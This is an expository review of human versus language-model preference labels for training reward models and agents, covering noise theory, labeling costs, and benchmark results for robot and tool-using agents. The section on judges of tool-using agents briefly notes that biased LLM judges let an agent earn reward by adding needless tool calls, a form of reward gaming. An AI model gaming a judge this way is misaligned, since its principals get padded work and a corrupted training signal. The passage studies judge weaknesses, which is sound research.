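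Suppose the labeler answers n questions, spread evenly over d items or over all their pairs. With scores, the average squared error per item is ds²/n. With comparisons, the best possible method has a worst-case error between 0.0008κ × dc²/n and (5/κ²) × dc²/n. Here κ = Φ(2B/c) × (1 − Φ(2B/c)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and B is the largest absolute value a quality can take.

Both errors are proportional to d/n, so the better format depends on the noise and the range of qualities, not on the number of items or labels. Comparisons are guaranteed to have the smaller error if s² is greater than 5c²/κ². Because κ is at most ¼, this requires scores to have at least 80 times the error variance of comparisons. If B equals c, κ is 0.022 and the factor rises to about 10,000. Scores are guaranteed to have the smaller error only if s² is less than 0.0008κc². The theorem doesn't determine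 which format is better in the wide range between these thresholds, and the 2015 paper also leaves the exact boundary open.

The true threshold is probably much lower. When items differ in quality by much less than the noise, a labeler who reported each perceived difference as a number would produce an error per item of about dc²/2n. Reporting only the winner keeps 2/π, or 64%, of that information, which raises the error to 0.79dc²/n. Comparisons then have lower error than scores if s² is greater than 0.79c². But each comparison requires reading two segments, so the same amount of reading yields twice as many scores, and the threshold becomes 1.57c².

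If a labeler compared two segments by silently scoring each and subtracting, the comparison's error variance c² would be twice the score's error variance s², and scores would be the better choice. Comparisons are better only if seeing the segments together removes a good part of the error, such as the error from a scoring scale that shifts from one question to the next.

People seem to make fewer errors when they compare two items directly than when they score each one. Shah and colleagues gave workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, seven tasks such as estimating ages from photographs or counting spelling mistakes. About half of the 100 workers on each task gave numbers, which the researchers then turned into comparisons, and the rest compared pairs. In the 2015 version of the results, direct comparisons had fewer errors on six of the seven tasks. When workers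 judged the areas of circles, 6% of direct comparisons were wrong, against 17% of those derived from numbers.

They also combined the answers of five workers at a time to estimate the true values on three tasks. Comparisons gave a clearly smaller squared error than scores for distances between cities (0.168 against 0.330) and a somewhat smaller one for the pitch of sounds (0.444 against 0.508). For spelling mistakes, where both formats had been almost equally noisy, the error from scores was about the same or slightly smaller (0.350 against 0.358 for comparisons).

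Workers who compared items also finished sooner on every task, typically in a little over half the time, though they may have given fewer answers. A language model, by contrast, has to read twice as much to compare, so it needs a larger gain in accuracy than a person does to make comparisons worthwhile. Shah and colleagues recommend measuring the noise of both formats on a few items with known answers before choosing, and a simulator makes this easy.

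### Ratings on a distorted scale

The model above assumes that a score is right on average. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies raters whose scale is distorted but who still rank everything correctly. In its example, the average rating is the square of the true reward, so a true reward of 0.1 gets an average rating of 0.01. The setting is simpler than robot control because each attempt consists of a single action and the learner has a fixed dataset.

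Averaging n ratings can detect a gap of roughly 1/√n on the rater's scale. Near the bottom of a squared scale, that corresponds to a true gap of n^(−1/4), so the learner can keep choosing an action that is worse by that amount. With unbiased comparisons, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Ignoring constants, 10,000 labels reduce the loss to 0.01 with comparisons but only to 0.1 with these ratings. Halving the loss takes four times as many comparisons or 16 times as many ratings.

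A distorted scale can slow learning, and it can also make the worse action look better. In the earlier example, pulling gently leaves the drawer half open, which is worth 0.6, while yanking earns 0.5 on average. A rater who squares the values gives the half-open drawer 0.36, so yanking looks better however many ratings we collect. The theorems of Ji and colleagues don't cover this case because they deal with a single action whose outcome is certain, where putting the outcomes in the right order is enough.

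When the comparisons have the same distortion as the ratings, the ratio of ratings needed to comparisons needed in a problem with two actions is less than a quarter of the variance of the rating noise. The problem therefore takes fewer ratings than comparisons whenever that variance is at most 4, on a scale where average ratings lie between 0 and 1. Part of this advantage comes from how noisy the comparisons in the model are. With rewards between 0 and 1, the Bradley-Terry formula has the labeler choose the best possible action over the worst at most 73% of the time.

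The advantage of comparisons in this theory comes from the assumption that they are less distorted. Ji and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable for people because comparisons have worked better in practice. That inference is weaker for language models, since agents trained on a model's ratings have sometimes beaten agents trained on its comparisons.

### Paying once or paying for every attempt

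A reward model turns labeling into a one-time cost. The 20,000 pairs that Wang and colleagues allowed for a MetaWorld task would cost between $64 and $104 at the prices in the first table. Scoring 20,000 single images would cost $52, while scoring each of two million steps directly would cost $5,200. Researchers can reuse the labels for new training runs, as long as the agents don't reach situations the labels don't cover.

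When a judge ranks every group of attempts, the cost recurs throughout training. Suppose each attempt by a tool-using agent takes 10,000 tokens. To score a group of 16, the judge reads 160,000 tokens, which costs $0.32. A seeded knockout takes 60 calls, in which the judge reads 1.2 million tokens, costing $2.40. Over 10,000 groups, scoring costs $3,200 and the knockout costs $24,000, excluding the judge's output. The difference could pay for a more accurate scoring judge, or for averaging several scores per attempt.

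A reward model saves less money for an agent whose attempts contain 10,000 tokens of searches and reasoning. A robot's reward model is a small network that reads an image, but this agent's reward model would have to be a language model, which would cost money to run on each attempt.

### The price of a person and the price of a model

In the best-known price comparison, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), Lee, Phatale and colleagues estimated that a language model could choose between two summaries for $0.06, while a human label cost $0.67. They based the model's price on GPT-4's rates at the time, $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. Each question took about 830 tokens of input and 61 of reasoning, which they counted twice to cover both orders of the summaries. They based the human price on 304 words of reading at a commercial annotation service's rate of $0.11 per 50 words.

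At GPT-4.1's rates, the same two calls would cost 0.4 cents, about a thirteenth of the original estimate. At GPT-4.1-nano's rates of $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written, they would cost 0.02 cents. If the human price stayed the same, it would have gone from 11 times the model's price to more than 100 times in about two years.

The price gap between people and the model is much smaller for short robot clips because people judge them quickly. Christiano and colleagues' workers needed about four seconds per pair, which costs 1.7 cents at an assumed wage of $15 an hour, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cents for the model in the first table. Labeling 20,000 pairs would take one person about 22 hours and cost $333, three to five times the model's price. Shah and colleagues paid 20 cents per task of 10 to 25 items, so a worker who scored the items earned 0.8 to 2 cents per score.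 The commercial rate for reading 304 words is a poor estimate of the cost in either case.

These prices don't account for accuracy. GPT-4.1-nano costs a twentieth as much per token as GPT-4.1, but a comparison that is right 90% of the time carries 27 times as much information as one that is right 58.2% of the time. If switching to the cheaper model lowered accuracy from 90% to 58.2%, each bit of information would cost more, and the agent would have to take more steps to produce enough pairs to label.

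## How close do language-model labels come to human labels?

Researchers have directly compared language-model and human labels for written answers, and training on the cheaper language-model labels worked about as well as training on human ones. For robots, most papers that claim to match "ground truth" or even "human" labels compared the language model's labels with those of a computer program.

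### Three yardsticks

Researchers judge an agent trained on a language model's labels by comparing it with agents trained in one of three other ways:

- **On human labels.** People watch the segments and judge them.
- **On scripted labels.** A program adds up the environment's own reward over each segment and prefers the higher total.
- **On the reward itself.** The agent receives the environment's reward at every step, without labels or a reward model.

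Scripted labels apply the reward function without error, but they are only as good as that function. Suppose the official reward for the drawer task gives up to 2 points for having the hand near the handle and up to 10 for opening the drawer. An image of the hand resting on the handle of a shut drawer earns 2 points. An image of a drawer that is 5% open, with the hand slipping away, might earn 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 points. The script labels the shut drawer as better, while a person told only "open the drawer" would probably prefer the slightly open one. A language model that agrees with the person is then marked wrong when compared with the scripted label.

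Training directly on the task's reward function is usually the hardest baseline to match, because the agent learns how much each step is worth. But training on labels can do better if the reward function guides the agent poorly along the way.

Wang and colleagues trained robot agents on a vision-language model's comparisons of images. These agents matched or beat agents trained on scripted labels on six of seven tasks, all except cloth folding. The scripted labels, which Wang and colleagues call "GT preference", short for ground truth, and treat as a theoretical upper limit, are error-free labels from the official reward. The result shows that the model's errors did little harm. The experiment included no human labels, so it doesn't show how the model compares with people.

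### People against scripts

In 2017, before language models could do the labeling, Christiano and colleagues used all three yardsticks in one experiment. On the eight simulated robotics tasks mentioned earlier, they compared agents trained on 700 human comparisons with agents trained on 350, 700 or 1,400 scripted comparisons and with agents trained on the true reward.

Human labels were usually slightly less effective than scripted ones. A human label was 50% to 100% as useful as a scripted one, depending on the task. But human labels clearly did better on Ant, the four-legged robot. The instructions had asked people to prefer a robot that stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint. Agents trained with 1,400 scripted labels did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward guided them more smoothly.

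They also trained agents to play seven Atari video games, using 5,500 human comparisons per game. On most games, human labels did as well as the same number of scripted labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer scripted labels. Two games stood out:

- **Qbert.** The agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to watch.
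- **Enduro.** In this racing game, an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom sees a reward. People gave credit for any progress toward overtaking, and their agent beat the one trained on the game's score.

If the same pattern held today, a language model that matched scripted labels would usually match or beat people. But people can also give useful guidance that the official reward lacks, as they did on Ant and Enduro, so human labels can work better than scripted ones.

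Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error in the reward model by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. The model replaces the Bradley-Terry probability P with 0.9P + 0.05, which never exceeds 95%. This limits the effect of a careless mistake. When the predicted returns differ by 5, a label that contradicts the prediction gives a loss of 5.0 under the plain formula and 2.9 under the adjusted one. The adjustment would presumably also suit a language model that sometimes mislabels an obvious pair.

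Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 human comparisons of how a simulated vehicle drove off-road to a goal. People also ticked reasons for their choices, such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness", and the reward model learned to predict these too. Adding the learned reward to the environment's reward raised the success rate from 67.5% to 77.5%. Scripted labels would be a poor standard here, since the study aimed to capture what people want beyond the environment's reward. Nayak and colleagues did not test a language model on the same pairs.

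### One robot study with expert labels

*PRIMT* is the only robot study here that checks a language model's labels against human experts. It uses GPT-4o in two roles, reading each trajectory as lists of numbers in one and looking at selected images in the other. In each role, GPT-4o answers every question several times, with the trajectories in random order, and the majority answer is used.

Fixed rules then combine the two verdicts. If they agree and at least one is confident, that verdict becomes the label. If they conflict, the rules favor the image reader when the trajectories look very different and the number reader when one trajectory is much jerkier than the other. If neither is confident, the pair gets no label.

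The comparison with experts covered 200 pairs from one MetaWorld task, pressing a button. The researchers sorted the pairs into 20 groups by how different they looked, and again by how differently the robot moved. The model that read images generally agreed with the experts more often when the pairs looked more different, and the model that read numbers generally did so when the movements differed more. With about ten pairs per group, a group's accuracy has a standard error of around 13 points if the true accuracy is 80%, so only the overall trend is informative. No agent learned from the experts' labels.

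The researchers trained five agents per method on each of eight tasks, with up to 20,000 comparisons per agent. The *PRIMT* agents came close to those trained on scripted labels and beat them on two tasks, sweeping a cube into a hole and inserting a peg. On a harder task, in which two arms fit a peg into a hole, the final success rates were 64% for *PRIMT*, 78% for scripted labels and 33% for the method of Wang and colleagues. Agents trained on the environment's dense reward did best on all eight main tasks.

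In one of the paper's cost comparisons, the performance in the "Human" row comes from scripted labels, and the cost comes from an assumed price of 5 to 10 cents per label, or $1,000 to $2,000 for 20,000 labels. The paper concludes that its method performs within 1% to 3% of human feedback at less than a tenth of the cost. But unlike labels from real people, the scripted labels never contain mistakes or useful hints.

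The comparison with scripted labels doesn't isolate the quality of the labels either. *PRIMT* also gives the reward model 200 trajectories generated with a language model's help and edited copies of good trajectories that show which step made the difference. The scripted-label agents apparently received neither. *PRIMT*'s agents did clearly worse without the edited copies. They can therefore come close to the scripted-label agents even if many of *PRIMT*'s labels are wrong.

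### A preference model trained on robot videos

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *VLP*, trained their own labeler instead of prompting a general-purpose one. They used hand-written control programs to record expert, half-finished and random attempts at 45 MetaWorld tasks. Expert attempts are ranked above half-finished ones, and half-finished ones above random ones. The training data also includes pairs of videos from different tasks, where the video that fits the instruction is preferred, and pairs where neither video fits the instruction, which count as ties.

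The resulting model learned from comparisons, but it takes one video and one instruction and outputs a score. The label for a pair comes from comparing the two scores, so the order of the videos can't affect it.

Liu and colleagues tested it on five tasks left out of training, with 100 comparisons per task. Agents learned from a fixed dataset using three algorithms. P-IQL fits a reward model first, IPL skips the reward model, and CPL trains the policy directly on the comparisons. The table shows success rates averaged over five runs, first with scripted labels and then with the model's labels.

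| Task | Labels that match the script | P-IQL | IPL | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 93% | 72.6% → 90.1% | 50.6% → 56.0% | 74.5% → 83.9% |
| Close a drawer | 96% | 49.3% → 64.9% | 64.3% → 63.2% | 45.6% → 57.5% |
| Open a window | 98% | 62.4% → 69.7% | 54.1% → 61.4% | 91.6% → 99.1% |
| Close a door | 100% | 79.2%, same | 61.5%, same | 98.5%, same |
| Close a faucet | 100% | 51.1%, same | 45.4%, same | 80.0%, same |

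On the last two tasks the model gave the same labels as the script, so the results are identical. On the other three, the model's labels led to better results in eight of nine comparisons. Liu and colleagues suspect that the official rewards for these tasks don't represent the goal accurately. That may be right, but a gain of up to 17.5 points is surprisingly large when only 2% to 7% of the labels differed.

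The 97.4% average agreement with the script is far above the accuracy of the general-purpose labelers described earlier. If the test pairs also mixed expert, half-finished and random attempts, many would have been easy to label. The main experiments use no human labels, so they show only that a trained labeler can imitate a script very well on unfamiliar tasks of the same kind.

### Sending the doubtful pairs to people

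A language model can also provide most of the labels, with people providing the rest. In *Preference VLM* (2025), a vision-language model labels every sampled pair. These labels are then classified as reliable or uncertain, and people label some of the uncertain pairs until a fixed budget runs out. *Preference VLM* reports a success rate on MetaWorld tasks similar to that of earlier methods, with as few as half the human labels.

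The choice of pairs matters. Suppose the model labels 90% of 700 easy pairs and 55% of 300 hard pairs correctly, while people label 90% of both kinds correctly.

| Who labels the 1,000 pairs | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Model only | 795 |
| People label 300 random pairs | About 827 |
| People label the 300 hard pairs | 900 |

The gain depends on identifying the hard pairs. If the model confidently misreads every image in which the arm hides the drawer, those pairs stay in the trusted group and people never see them. The reduction in human labels also doesn't show how good the model's labels are on their own, since a method could halve the number of human labels needed with a fairly weak model.

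### Training on both kinds of label

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues directly compared human and language-model labels on written answers. The human comparisons came from public datasets with tens of thousands of pairs, and the others came from a language model, PaLM 2. For each source, they fitted a reward model to the comparisons and trained an agent, also a language model, on its predictions. People then judged the agents' answers without knowing which agent had written each one.

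| Task | Measure | Model's labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Preferred to the starting model | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful conversation | Preferred to the starting model | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless conversation | Answers judged harmless | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons, people preferred the agent trained on the language model's labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% of the time for helpful conversation. The agent trained on the language model's labels did better on harmlessness, where the starting model scored 64%.

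They also tested scores as rewards. During training, the labeler gave a probability to each rating from 1 to 10 for an answer, and the average rating, weighted by those probabilities, became the reward. On summaries, agents trained this way beat the starting model 74% of the time, about as often as agents trained on human comparisons did. They also won 60% of direct matches against agents whose reward model was trained on comparisons from a labeler of the agent's own size.

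The gain in that last result may come from dropping the reward model rather than from using scores instead of comparisons, since both changed at once. The scoring labeler judged the agent's newest answers directly, while the other agents learned from a reward model fitted in advance. Such a model has to judge answers that drift away from the ones it was trained on.

These results may not carry over to robots. A summarization labeler reads text, as it was built to do, and each attempt is a single answer. A robot's labeler has to interpret images or lists of coordinates, and it cannot practically judge every step.

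### How often people disagree

People also make mistakes and disagree with each other, so even a perfect labeler would not always agree with them. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings of individual written answers and comparisons of the same answers, then checked whether the higher-rated answer was also the preferred one. The ratings and comparisons disagreed about 60% of the time, both for people and for a language model.

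Two labelers choosing between two answers at random would disagree only half the time, so the figure presumably includes many ties, such as when two answers have equal ratings but one clearly wins the comparison. Ties weren't the only source of disagreement, though. People tended to rate dense answers higher but cared more about accuracy when comparing answers.

Models trained on rankings did better than models trained on ratings when the evaluation used rankings, but not when it used ratings. Whether language-model labels appear to be as good as human labels can therefore depend on whether people ranked or rated the outputs.

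*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the best recent figures for trajectories of tool-using agents. Its benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, contains pairs of trajectories in which one is better than the other. Two people independently chose the better trajectory in 291 of these pairs, and a third settled disagreements.

The paper reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

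kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If both people choose each side half the time, chance agreement is 50%, so a kappa of 0.71 means they agreed on 85.5% of pairs. If their errors are also independent and equally frequent, each person is right with probability (1 + √kappa)/2, which is 92% for a kappa of 0.71 and 96% for 0.86.

These figures are probably higher than they would be for a random sample of an agent's attempts. Wang, Hu and colleagues had already discarded ambiguous pairs, and the two people followed a written rubric for each kind of task.

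Human error also means that a language model's rate of agreement with people can differ from its accuracy. Suppose a person is right on 92% of pairs and a model agrees with that person on 78%. If their errors are independent, the model is right on (0.78 − 0.08) / (0.92 − 0.08), or 83%, of pairs. If people and models share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, this calculation overestimates the model's accuracy.

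### Judges of tool-using agents

The same benchmark tested language models as judges. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. For each kind of task, the table shows the agreement between the two people, calculated from kappa as above, and the accuracy of the best automatic judge. For planning, the accuracy is the average over four subsets.

| Task | Audited pairs | Kappa | Agreement between two people | Best judge | Its accuracy |
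|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing unsafe requests | 51 | 0.86 | 93% | GPT-5 | 84.8% |
| Irrelevant or missing tools | 80 | 0.81 | 90.5% | Gemini 3 Flash | 75.6% |
| Recovering from errors | 80 | 0.75 | 87.5% | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 75.4% |
| Complex planning | 80 | 0.71 | 85.5% | Qwen-Plus | 74.1% |

No judge was best on every type of task. Qwen-Plus had the highest overall average, 70.0%, but scored only 55.9% on unsafe requests. GPT-5 was best on unsafe requests but scored 45.8% on hard multi-turn planning tasks, which is worse than guessing.

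The two percentage columns measure slightly different things. The correct answers came from a panel of three language-model judges with further automatic checks, so a tested judge's accuracy is its agreement with that panel. The audit reports how often the two people agreed with each other, not with the panel. Still, people following a rubric agreed on these pairs much more often than most tested judges chose the correct answer, which suggests people are better at judging long trajectories. The tested models have since had successors.

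Some of the judges' errors were systematic. They often preferred an agent that made unnecessary tool calls to one that answered directly, so an agent could earn reward by adding needless calls. They also gave credit for repeating a failed call unchanged. Accuracy fell as the trajectories got longer, and beyond 32,000 tokens several judges did worse than chance.

The benchmark also included reward models that score one trajectory at a time. The best of these averaged 69.2%, almost the same as the best judge that compared two trajectories. The scoring models' accuracy also fell more gradually as trajectories got longer, which fits the fact that a comparison requires reading both trajectories at once. But the scoring models and the comparison judges were different models with different training, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of the format itself.

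### Which formats have been tested against people

The evidence on human labels is uneven across formats.

| Format | Are the labels like people's? | Do agents learn as well as from people's labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preferences | Tested on written answers and on 200 pairs from one robot task | Yes for written answers; untested for robots |
| Scores | Tested on written answers | About equal to human comparisons for summaries; no test against human scores |
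| Ratings in a few classes | Robot labels checked against task completion, not people | Untested |
| Rankings of a group | Untested for robots; for tool-using agents, people checked only the final evaluation | Untested |

Ratings come closest to allowing a direct comparison of human and language-model labels. White and colleagues trained simulated robots on human ratings and Luu and colleagues trained them on Gemini's, but the two studies used different tasks and different numbers of rating classes. Katkuri and colleagues tested one of the newest labelers, GPT-5.6 Luna, but their experiments included no human rankings.
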